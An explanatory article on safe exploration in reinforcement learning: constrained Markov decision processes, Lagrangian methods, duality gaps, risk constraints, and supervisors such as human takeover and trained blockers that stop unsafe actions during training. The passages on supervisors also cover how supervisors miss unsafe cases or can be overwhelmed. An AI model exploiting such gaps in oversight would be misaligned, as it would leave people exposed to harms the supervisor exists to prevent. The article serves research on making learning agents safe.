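# Supervisors that detect safety violations during training, and constrained reinforcement learning

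## Why is training by trial and error a safety problem?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions by acting, receiving a numerical score for the results, and changing its behaviour to raise the score. Engineers have used it to beat the best human players at Go and to control robots, and they now use it to train language models. Training this way is a safety problem because the program has to make mistakes in order to learn from them, and some mistakes injure people or wreck equipment. One response is constrained reinforcement learning, in which engineers state safety requirements as limits, separate from the score, and the program searches only for behaviour that stays within them. Another is to add a supervisor (a person, a trained classifier or a formal program) that flags or blocks whatever breaches the requirements.

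### How an agent learns

The program that learns is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. For a program learning to drive, the state could be the camera picture and the speed, the actions could be steering, accelerating and braking, and the reward could be a point for every ten metres of progress. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. One run from start to end is an episode, the record of its states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

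In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. These start out more or less arbitrary, so the first episodes are nearly random steering and braking. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the numbers so that actions become more likely in similar states if they came before a better return than expected, and less likely if they came before a worse one. The agent then drives again with the altered policy.

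Nobody tells the agent the correct action, and consequences often arrive late. A car that leaves the road in a bend made its error seconds earlier, and the agent needs many repetitions to learn which action caused the failure. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their simpler simulated robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a newer set of simulated safety tests, gave each method 500 million steps. A training run is therefore a long series of policies, each of which acts in the environment for a while before the next replaces it. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same vocabulary to machines as different as drones that support communication networks and language models that learn to reason.

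### The safe exploration problem

An agent learning by trial and error has to try actions that look worse on present evidence, because it would never find a better action by only repeating its best one so far. Researchers call this exploration, and the common methods are crude. One picks an action at random every so often, and another treats anything untried as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, points out that neither method includes any attempt to avoid danger. That hardly matters in an Atari game, where the worst outcome is a lower score, but a robot helicopter can crash. The paper adds that cleverer exploration could do even more damage, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may cause more harm than one that acts at random.

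*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem for "model-free" agents, which learn directly from outcomes and build no model to predict them. Without prior knowledge, such an agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. The paper distinguishes catastrophes from ordinary poor performance. A car learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian, even on the first day.

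OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail while people are working nearby. A barrier would protect them, but many systems work in places where nobody can put one up. Ray and colleagues also give an example of non-physical harm, in which question-answering systems give false information about medical emergencies. The safe exploration problem is how to let an agent try new behaviour during training without breaching its safety requirements.

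A human learner starts with much more knowledge than an agent trained by trial and error. A seventeen-year-old at her first driving lesson doesn't need to hit a pedestrian to learn not to, because she already has years of knowledge about heavy objects and injuries. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book, and notes that it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. The natural approach is to give the agent some prior knowledge too.

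The most common approach is to let the crashes happen in a simulator. An accurate simulator largely solves the problem, and most of the successes of reinforcement learning have come from training in simulation. This works less well when the environment includes people, because they change their behaviour in response to the machine, and Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate that accurately for many tasks. *Absolutist AI* (2023) treats a sandbox as the most straightforward remedy, but says that some risk of extremely harmful actions after deployment remains however good the sandbox training was. Ray and colleagues expected such gaps between simulation and reality to push training into the real world. Research on the problem still relies on simulators, though. *SafeExplorer* (2026) aims to make physical robots fall less often while they learn, but it reports experiments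 only in simulation and leaves hardware experiments for later.

Human demonstrations are another source of knowledge. An agent that starts by copying a competent driver is far safer than one that starts at random, but its copy will be imperfect, and later trial-and-error training can reintroduce dangerous behaviour. Engineers can also hard-code the avoidance of known dangers, for instance by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works only if the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they probably can't do for an agent running a power grid. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that some violations during training are inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge.

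### Safety during training and safety after it

People often confuse whether the finished policy is safe with whether every policy used during training was safe. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that traditional reinforcement learning focuses on the final policy and overlooks how the agent behaves while it is still learning.

The safety of training and the safety of the finished policy can differ in either direction. A program that crashed several thousand times in a simulator can end up with a safe driving policy, and nobody minds the simulated crashes. The same crashes on public roads would be indefensible. Conversely, a learner driver whose instructor braked for her at every junction may still be dangerous on her own, even though she had no accidents during her lessons. A clean training record is weak evidence that a policy is safe if someone else prevented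 the accidents.

Careful experiments therefore measure safety during training separately from the safety of the final policy. Ray and colleagues use a signal called the cost, which counts unsafe events separately from the reward. They report the cost of the final policy and also the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They want the training figure to include everything the agent did, and object to using only separate test runs, in which it may behave better. Tomilin and colleagues judge whether a policy is safe on 128 episodes after training has ended, and report violations during training separately. Some methods address only one of the two kinds of safety. *SafeExplorer* claims that its method changes how safely training arrives at a policy, but not what the finished policy can do.

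Training and deployment are no longer clearly separate when an agent keeps learning after it is deployed. The agent is then acting on a policy that is still changing, so a good score at the end of training is much weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

### Why a large penalty is not enough

The obvious remedy is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. Designers often do this, and it can work. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulator that tracks the damage robots do as they handle objects, subtracts a weighted damage penalty from the task reward. A policy trained from scratch this way on a plate-placing task completed it safely more than 80% of the time, while policies trained without the damage information almost never did so. However, the designer still has to choose the weight, and the right weight is hard to know in advance.

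OpenAI illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each trip pays 10. Careful driving completes 5 trips an hour with one collision per 1,000 trips, and reckless driving completes 10 trips an hour with one collision per 50. With a fine of 100, reckless driving earns 80 an hour and careful driving earns 49.50, so the agent learns to drive recklessly. The fine has to exceed roughly 256 before careful driving earns more. Above 10,000, even careful driving loses money, so the best policy is to stay parked.

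A designer who knew all those rates could pick a fine in the middle of the range, but the rates can only be learned through training, and the range shifts whenever the fare changes. Its upper end is also much lower early in training, when the agent collides often however it drives, so even a modest fine makes standing still the best option. Ray and colleagues make the general point that nobody can check, before running the algorithm, which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with two penalised agents, one using a penalty of 1 and the other 1,000, which suggests how little guidance designers have in choosing a value.

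A penalty, whatever its size, has no effect on the policy until the first accident occurs. A larger penalty may reduce the number of collisions, but it can't eliminate them. The problem is worse for model-free methods that keep no store of past experience. Ray and colleagues write that such agents "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

### Constraints and supervisors

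Constraints mainly address the problem of choosing the penalty. The designer of the self-driving car sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the penalty for as long as the car exceeds it. The constraint is a limit on the cost, which here measures collisions and is kept separate from the reward. Ray and colleagues also expect a separate cost to transfer between tasks more easily than a reward would, because a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

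It is less clear that constraints make the training itself safe. Ray and colleagues argue that they do, provided the algorithm also satisfies them while it explores. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the formalism does not by itself describe how to do it. For example, an algorithm that increases a penalty in response to collisions is still learning from collisions that happen during training.

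A supervisor supplies knowledge that the agent lacks. Saunders and colleagues compare the person who sits in a self-driving car, ready to take the wheel, to a licensed driver accompanying a learner. Once the supervisor judges something unsafe, that judgment can have three effects.

A supervisor that detects a violation can change the learning signal. When a driving instructor complains about late braking, the learner brakes earlier next time. With an artificial agent, the complaint becomes a negative reward, or the instructor's correction goes into the training data. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robots that learn in the real world, describes earlier systems of both kinds. Changing the learning signal improves later policies, but by itself it does nothing about a car that is already braking late.

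A supervisor that replaces unsafe actions before they reach the environment is called a blocker. Saunders and colleagues built one by having a person block actions, then training a classifier on that person's decisions. Blocking protects bystanders however bad the agent's policy is, provided it happens in time. But it can also mislead the agent, because the agent's experience then includes a dangerous action with a harmless result. Saunders and colleagues correct this by penalising every blocked action, so the agent can learn about the danger without the harm occurring. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method, MASE, which penalises the agent before a violation and assumes the agent can call on an emergency stop, such as human intervention.

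Engineers can also use a supervisor's verdict to discard a policy that fails its tests, or to halt training and find out what went wrong. The supervisor then acts like a driving examiner, who fails bad drivers rather than correcting their steering. It has time to judge a whole pattern of behaviour, but if the evidence comes from the real world, the agent has already committed any violation the supervisor finds.

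All of this depends on how good the supervisor is. A supervisor can miss an unsafe case or raise a false alarm on a safe one. A human supervisor also gets tired and costs money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that agents may take exploratory actions too often or too fast for people to check, and Saunders and colleagues rule out having anyone watch an agent for 100 million steps. Human takeover has nonetheless become a working practice in robot learning, although the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that in one such system, Sirius, it provides no formal safety guarantees. Much of the research on supervisors tries to replace the human with software. In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to give control back. That agent learns at the same time as the policy it corrects, so a person stays ready to take over from both.

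## How is a safety constraint written down mathematically?

The usual way to write down a safety constraint is to add a second score, with an upper limit, to the Markov decision process that reinforcement learning already uses as its model. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.

### The model and the limit

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The word "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

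A policy, written $\pi$, assigns a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, and a randomised policy spreads it over several. The expected return $J_r(\pi)$ is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce. Many papers also multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

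A CMDP adds one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. The expected cost $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ works exactly like the expected return, with the cost in place of the reward. A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit, so the feasible set is

$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k\}$$

and the problem is to find the policy in that set with the highest expected return:

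$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J_r(\pi).$$

The mathematician Eitan Altman worked out much of the theory in the 1990s. Ray and colleagues call his framework the de facto standard for describing feasible sets.

The cost function is often simple. In Safety Gym it is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on every other step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) counts visits to unsafe states that end the episode. An episode can end only once, so its total cost is 0 or 1, and the expected cost is the probability of failure.

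*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) also uses a binary cost, because the user then only has to recognise a violation and can read the limit as a probability. However, the paper discounts the cost, so a late failure counts for less than an early one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a failure. If every failure came at step 100, a limit of 0.05 would allow failures in nearly 14% of episodes.

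### An example with two routes

Suppose a delivery van makes one trip per episode and has two possible routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 and has a 0.2 probability of an accident, which counts as one unit of cost. The long route earns a reward of 6 and never leads to an accident. The limit on the expected cost is 0.05.

Let $p$ be the probability that the van takes the short route. Its expected return is $10p + 6(1-p)$, or $6 + 4p$, and its expected cost is $0.2p$. The return rises with $p$, so the best policy makes $p$ as large as the limit allows. Setting $0.2p = 0.05$ gives $p = 0.25$. The van takes the short route a quarter of the time, gets an average return of 7, and has an accident on one trip in twenty.

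Neither deterministic policy does as well. Always taking the short route earns 10 but has four times the permitted accident rate, while always taking the long route meets the limit but earns only 6. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any other, so the need to randomise comes from the constraint.

Suppose the designer drops the limit and instead fines the van $\lambda$ for each accident. The short route is then worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$, and the long route is worth 6. With a fine of 19, the short route is worth 6.2, so the van always takes it and breaks the original limit. With a fine of 21, the short route is worth 5.8, so the van never takes it and earns 6. The two routes are worth the same only when the fine is exactly 20. Every mixture of them is then equally good, so the van has no reason to take the short route the correct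 quarter of the time rather than always.

No fine makes the van prefer the policy its designer wants. This differs from the earlier self-driving car example, where a wide range of fines produced careful driving and the designer's problem was to find that range.

The fine of 20 is the Lagrange multiplier of this problem. The name comes from the Lagrangian, a formula that combines the return and the constraint into one quantity:

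$$L(p, \lambda) = 6 + 4p - \lambda\,(0.2p - 0.05).$$

The multiplier also measures how much reward the van gains per unit increase in the safety limit. If the designer raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, the van can take the short route 30% of the time and earn 7.2. The reward rises by 0.2 for a 0.01 increase in the limit, or 20 per unit.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, compares choosing a policy for a CMDP to playing rock, paper, scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her, so her only safe choice is to randomise evenly as well. Similarly, the right policy for a CMDP is the one that would still be best if the multiplier could change in response to it.

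It is hard to persuade people to accept randomised policies, as the same post acknowledges. A customer who learns that chance decided her case may reasonably ask who is accountable, and the post mentions autonomous driving as another area where this would matter. But requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce return, and even determining whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

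The amount of randomising can be small. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a problem with $M$ constraints has a feasible policy, it has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. For a van crossing a city with a thousand junctions under a single accident limit, some optimal policy randomises at one junction at most, between two roads.

### Occupancy measures and linear programs

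The van makes only one decision, so a line of algebra was enough. In a longer problem, an early choice changes which states the agent reaches later, and the return depends on the policy in a complicated way. Mathematicians avoid this by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the discounted case, with the expected visits at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$, it is

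$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies add up to 1. The expected return is the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, divided by $1-\gamma$, and the expected cost is the same expression with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are weighted sums of the unknown occupancies, so both are linear in them.

The occupancies can't be just any numbers, because an agent has to enter a state before it can act there. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, they have to satisfy

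$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a')$$

for every state. In words, the total occupancy of a state equals the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from other states. These equations are linear too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that any non-negative numbers that satisfy them are the occupancies of some policy.

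A CMDP with finitely many states and actions therefore becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_i$$

together with the equation above for every state. To turn the solution back into a policy, divide each $x(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of its state. The result is the probability of taking action $a$ there.

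For the van, the unknowns are $x_{\text{short}}$ and $x_{\text{long}}$, the shares of trips on the short and long routes. The program maximises $10x_{\text{short}} + 6x_{\text{long}}$, subject to the shares adding up to 1 and $0.2x_{\text{short}}$ being at most 0.05. The solution is $x_{\text{short}} = 0.25$ and $x_{\text{long}} = 0.75$, as before.

The recovered policy is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current state. A policy that depends on the whole history can do no better, because some memoryless policy has the same occupancies. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that memoryless policies are also optimal in discounted problems with a countably infinite set of states, and gives a linear program with infinitely many unknowns for those problems.

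The linear program has one unknown for every state-action pair and requires all the transition probabilities as input. Nobody could list every picture a car's camera might take or specify the transition probabilities of city traffic, which are unknown. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore search among policies directly, and many adjust the multiplier as they search.

### When pricing the constraint gives the right answer

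Adjusting a multiplier only makes sense if the best price leads back to the constrained problem. To check this, mathematicians compute the highest value of the Lagrangian at each price,

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \Big[ J_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\big) \Big].$$

When the Lagrange multiplier is fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one combined reward. Its optimal value, $g$, is never lower than the best return of the constrained problem, because the penalty terms don't reduce the value of a policy that satisfies the constraints. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes $g$, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best constrained return.

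When the fine $\lambda$ is below 20, the van always takes the short route and $g(\lambda) = 10 - 0.15\lambda$. Above 20, it always takes the long route and $g(\lambda) = 6 + 0.05\lambda$. So $g$ falls from 10 with no fine to 7 at a fine of 20, then rises. This minimum equals the best constrained return, so the gap is zero. If the designer allowed only deterministic policies, the best constrained return would drop to 6 while the minimum of $g$ stayed at 7, leaving a gap of 1.

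Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly inside every limit (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because a zero gap is normally a property of convex problems, and a CMDP is not convex when written in terms of its policy.

The proof averages the occupancy measures of two policies, each the best for its own set of limits. The average is also the occupancy measure of some policy, and that policy's return and costs are the averages of the original two. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limits, meaning that its graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Together with Slater's condition, this concavity implies that the duality gap is zero.

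The van's curve rises in a straight line from 6 at a limit of zero to 10 at a limit of 0.2, then stays flat. Because the slope is 20 all along the rising part, the same fine corresponds to every limit between 0 and 0.2, which is why a fine can't pick out the right policy.

Slater's condition is sufficient for a zero gap but not always necessary. With a limit of zero, no policy can keep the van strictly below the limit, so the condition fails, but the gap is still zero because a finite linear program with a solution never has a gap. Any fine above 20 then produces the right policy of always taking the long route. Altman (1998) had earlier shown in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that there is no gap between the two linear programs for certain problems with a countable set of states, "under appropriate conditions".

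These theorems cover all possible policies, but a real agent uses a neural network with a limited number of adjustable values. Paternain and colleagues argue that the loss from this restriction is small if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the occupancies differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each state can become an error of 0.1 in the occupancies. The result doesn't establish whether training will find a suitable network.

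The duality gap can reappear when the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case over a range of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a non-zero gap. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

A duality gap of zero guarantees less than Paternain and colleagues first concluded. They held that the constrained problem could be solved exactly through its dual, but the same four researchers qualified this two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). That paper describes an agent that patrols three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third, a hub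 where it can't stay for two steps running. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves at random, with equal probability, at every step.

No weighting of the regions teaches the agent to do this. If visits to both outer regions are worth less than visits to the hub, the agent returns to the hub as often as it can and spends half its time there, so the outer regions don't both get their third. If one outer region is worth more than everything else, the agent stays there forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy is equally good and the agent learns nothing. The duality gap is zero in every case, so the optimal policies are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the right multiplier, but there may be many others, and some of them break the constraints. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weights after training, so that the agent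 switches between regions and its time averages satisfy the constraints.

The problem can be worse outside reinforcement learning. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, considers trade-off curves that do sag. No fixed penalty can make a point in the sagging part optimal, even tied with other points. Finding out whether a curve sags near the limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

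### Kinds of constraint

The standard constraint is a limit on the expected total cost, but it is weak because it restricts only the average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. A car that arrives with plenty of charge on half its trips and runs out on the other half could still satisfy that limit. Researchers have therefore developed several constraints that are stricter or take a different form. The table applies five of them to the van.

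| Constraint | What it requires of the van | Largest share of short trips | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | At most 0.05 accidents per trip on average | 25% | 7 |
| Chance constraint | Probability of an accident on a trip at most 0.05 | 25% | 7 |
| Conditional value at risk | Average cost over the worst 10% of trips at most 0.05 | 2.5% | 6.10 |
| Per-state constraint | Expected cost of the choice at the fork at most 0.05 | 25% | 7 |
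| Hard constraint | No accident, ever | 0% | 6 |

Three of the rows agree only because the example has one decision and one possible accident of a fixed size. They disagree as soon as either of these changes.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some threshold. Suppose one in five trips on the short route ends in an accident, and each accident is a pile-up that counts as five units of cost. The expected cost of a short trip is then 1, so a limit of 0.05 on the average cost allows only one short trip in twenty. A chance constraint that limits the probability of an accident to 0.05 allows one in four, because it ignores how bad the accident is. A chance constraint therefore suits a designer who cares about how many episodes go wrong, but it is a poor choice if some accidents are much worse than others.

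Engineers can enforce a chance constraint with an expected-cost limit by choosing the costs carefully. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an episode of $T+1$ steps in which the probability of any unsafe step should be at most $\delta$. Each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the limit is zero. An episode's total cost is therefore its number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so a policy that meets the limit has an expected number of unsafe steps of at most $\delta$. Every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of an unsafe episode is also at most $\delta$. With discounting, the guarantee loosens slightly unless the designer tightens the costs.

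A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the expected-cost constraint. For example, a robot that is safe in 99% of its episodes but spends ten steps in danger in each of the others averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, which exceeds a limit of 0.05.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst share of episodes, for example the worst 10%. Averaging over the worst 10% of trips makes each accident count ten times as much, as long as fewer than 10% of trips have one. The limit then allows the van only one accident in 200 trips, so it takes the short route on one trip in forty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists applications where rare large losses matter most, such as investment portfolios and medical treatment. The designer has to pick both the share of episodes and the limit, and the result is sensitive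 to both. If the limit were 1 instead of 0.05, the van could take the short route every time, because no trip costs more than 1.

A per-state constraint applies separately in each state. Suppose half of the van's trips start from a depot where only the long route is available. An average limit then allows the van to take the short route on half of the remaining trips, because the safe trips bring the average down. A per-state constraint still limits it to a quarter of them. Under an average limit, people who live near the fork therefore face more danger because trips elsewhere are safe. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* demonstrates the general point with a two-state example in which the best policy depends on how likely the agent is to start in each state, so no single policy is best from every start. Per-state limits can also be too loose. A van that passes four forks, with a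 risk of 0.05 at each, satisfies all four limits, but the expected number of accidents is 0.2 per trip.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* classes constraints of this sort as instantaneous, meaning they must hold at every time step. It also distinguishes explicit constraints, which a program can check with a formula, from implicit ones, where the system is too complex for a formula and the agent must learn a function that evaluates each state and action.

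Hard constraints drop the averaging altogether. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes one version as

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big] = 1,$$

so that the total cost stays within the limit in every episode, leaving aside events of probability zero. Mathematicians say that the constraint holds "almost surely". *Saute RL* (2022) describes this formulation as much stronger than average and CVaR constraints. In the van's case, any limit below 1 rules out the short route completely.

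A hard constraint can also leave no feasible policy. If the long route had even a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, no way of driving would satisfy the constraint, and the designer would have to allow some risk or keep the van parked. Guarantees that a hard constraint will be met therefore usually rest on assumptions about what can't happen, and they may fail if those assumptions are wrong.

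Each of the five constraints applies to a single policy, and they cover the policies used during training only if the designer adds that requirement. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is unusual in requiring its constraints to hold almost surely even while the agent is learning. Turchetta and colleagues point out that a number of methods eventually find a nearly feasible policy but violate the constraints during training.

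### Should safety be separate from reward?

Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that the field should use constraints as its main way to express safety requirements. Their reasons were that a penalty is difficult to choose in advance, and that in engineering practice, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, which is naturally a constraint on its states and behaviour.

Safety requirements also tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make the system usefully safer. A limit expresses this directly. If the van's limit were 0.3, it could take the short route every time, the multiplier would be zero, and the constraint would not affect its behaviour. Under a fixed fine, the van would keep giving up income to avoid accidents that its designer had already decided to accept. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps several scores separate,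 but it has no standard equivalent of the limit.

Separate limits are also more attractive when there are many requirements. Berducci and Grosu note that a realistic autonomous driving application involves more than 200, and that working out their relative importance is difficult. A designer who uses constraints still has to choose a limit for each safety requirement. But each limit has its own meaning, such as a maximum probability of collision, while a weight in a combined reward has meaning only relative to the other weights.

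The reward hypothesis of Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conflicts with this. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The van is a counterexample to a strict reading, since no fixed reward for routes and accidents makes the right mixture the unique best policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the same claim about their patrolling agent, and stress that the task is not contrived. But their solution narrows the disagreement, because they add the current multipliers to the state and the agent then trains on an ordinary weighted reward. What a single reward can express depends partly on what the designer counts as the state, although their method still needs a separate rule to update the multipliers.

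A single reward is the better choice when we know how much harm an accident does, measured in the same units as the fare. The van should always take the short route if an accident does 15 units of harm, and never take it if an accident does 25. Randomising between routes would do worse in both cases. The argument for a limit is strongest when nobody can estimate that harm with confidence, or when a regulator has set a maximum accident rate.

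The more serious objection is that designers can make the same mistakes in a cost function as in a reward function. Many safety researchers worry chiefly about rewards that look correct but lead to unsafe behaviour because the designer left something out or rewarded the wrong thing. If the cost function has the same faults, then constrained reinforcement learning is, as Ray and colleagues word the criticism, "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

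In the easier version of Safety Gym's navigation task, the robot has to avoid hazardous areas on the floor. The room also contains a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost. The designers left the vase out of the cost on purpose, but if a designer forgot to include it, the policy could likewise satisfy every constraint and still break the vase. The experiments also combine all safety requirements into one cost, so touching a fragile object counts the same as touching a moving obstacle.

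Ray and colleagues reply that designers don't have to write costs by hand. Methods that learn a reward function from human judgments can learn a cost function in the same way, so constraints are compatible with that research. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separating costs from rewards makes learning easier, because dividing things to do from things to avoid narrows the search. They expect the easier transfer between tasks, mentioned earlier, to hold for learned costs too.

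The first part of the reply is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a learned cost function can also leave out the vase if no training example showed one being broken. The claims about easier learning and transfer are conjectures, as Ray and colleagues say, and their benchmark experiments don't test them. Transfer also depends on how the rule is written. A cost function that implements "do not strike a person" as a limit on the force a robot applies to skin will carry over from one factory to the next, but it may well prevent a surgical robot from performing surgery.

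## How do algorithms look for a policy that meets the constraints, and do they find one?

Linear programs work only for small problems with known transition probabilities. For other problems, algorithms start with some policy and improve it step by step, using the rewards and costs the agent collects. Some penalize cost with an adjustable weight, and others restrict each step to policies that appear to meet the constraints. By the end of training, many get close to a limit on average cost, though often by giving up a lot of return. They do much worse when the limit is zero, and most exceed the limit repeatedly during training.

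### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method treats the multiplier λ as a price and keeps adjusting it. The algorithm improves the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost. It then measures the policy's average cost per episode and changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The penalty weight rises when the cost exceeds the limit $d$ and falls otherwise, at a rate set by the step size $\alpha$. It never falls below zero, because a negative weight would reward the agent for accidents.

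The delivery van's best policy is to take the short route on a quarter of its trips. Suppose the fine starts at 0, the step size is 20, and the van switches completely to whichever route is worth more, choosing the short one in a tie. When the van takes the short route, it causes 0.2 accidents per trip, 0.15 over the limit, so the fine rises by 3. When it takes the long route, it is 0.05 under the limit, so the fine falls by 1.

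| Policy | Fine | Route | Accidents per trip | Next fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0, 3, 6, … 18 | short | 0.2 | 3, 6, 9, … 21 |
| 8 | 21 | long | 0 | 20 |
| 9 | 20 | short | 0.2 | 23 |
| 10 | 23 | long | 0 | 22 |
| 11 | 22 | long | 0 | 21 |
| 12 | 21 | long | 0 | 20 |
| 13 | 20 | short | 0.2 | 23 |

The first seven policies all have four times the permitted accident rate. From the ninth policy on, training repeats a cycle of one short-route policy and three long-route ones. Over a full cycle, the van averages 0.05 accidents per trip and a return of 7, the same as the best policy. But no single policy in the cycle is the best one, because the short-route policy breaks the accident limit and the other three give up reward unnecessarily. If training stops at policy 9, the designer gets a van that always takes the short route. A safer choice is to keep all four policies from a cycle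 and pick one at random for each trip.

The fine also reflects past violations. In this example it always equals 20 times the total excess so far, so the early violations never fully disappear from the average. Over the first 100 policies, the van averages 0.06 accidents per trip. A smaller step size makes the early phase worse. With a step size of 2, the van takes the short route for 67 policies before it first switches. With a step size of 200, it switches after one policy, but a real agent learns slowly, and large swings in the fine may make it abandon the task.

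In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found that a high starting multiplier of 1,000 kept their simplest simulated robot within its limit but could substantially reduce the return. They argue that starting high doesn't help in general, because the right multiplier changes as the agent acquires new skills. In one of their tests, which started from a multiplier of zero, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update. Then it learned to run, and its violations rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

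### Damping the oscillation

A neural network doesn't switch from one route to the other in a single update. It changes a little at a time, which creates a lag between the price and the behaviour. Suppose the van's share of short trips, $p$, now changes gradually, at a rate $\eta(4 - 0.2\lambda)$, while the fine changes at a rate $\alpha(0.2p - 0.05)$. When $p$ is above a quarter, the fine keeps rising. By the time $p$ has come back down to a quarter, the fine is at its highest, so the van goes on cutting its short trips well below the right share. The fine then drifts down and the swing reverses. If $u$ is the distance of $p$ from a quarter, the two rates combine into

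$$u'' = -0.04\,\eta\alpha\,u,$$

as long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1. This is the equation of a pendulum without friction, which never comes to rest.

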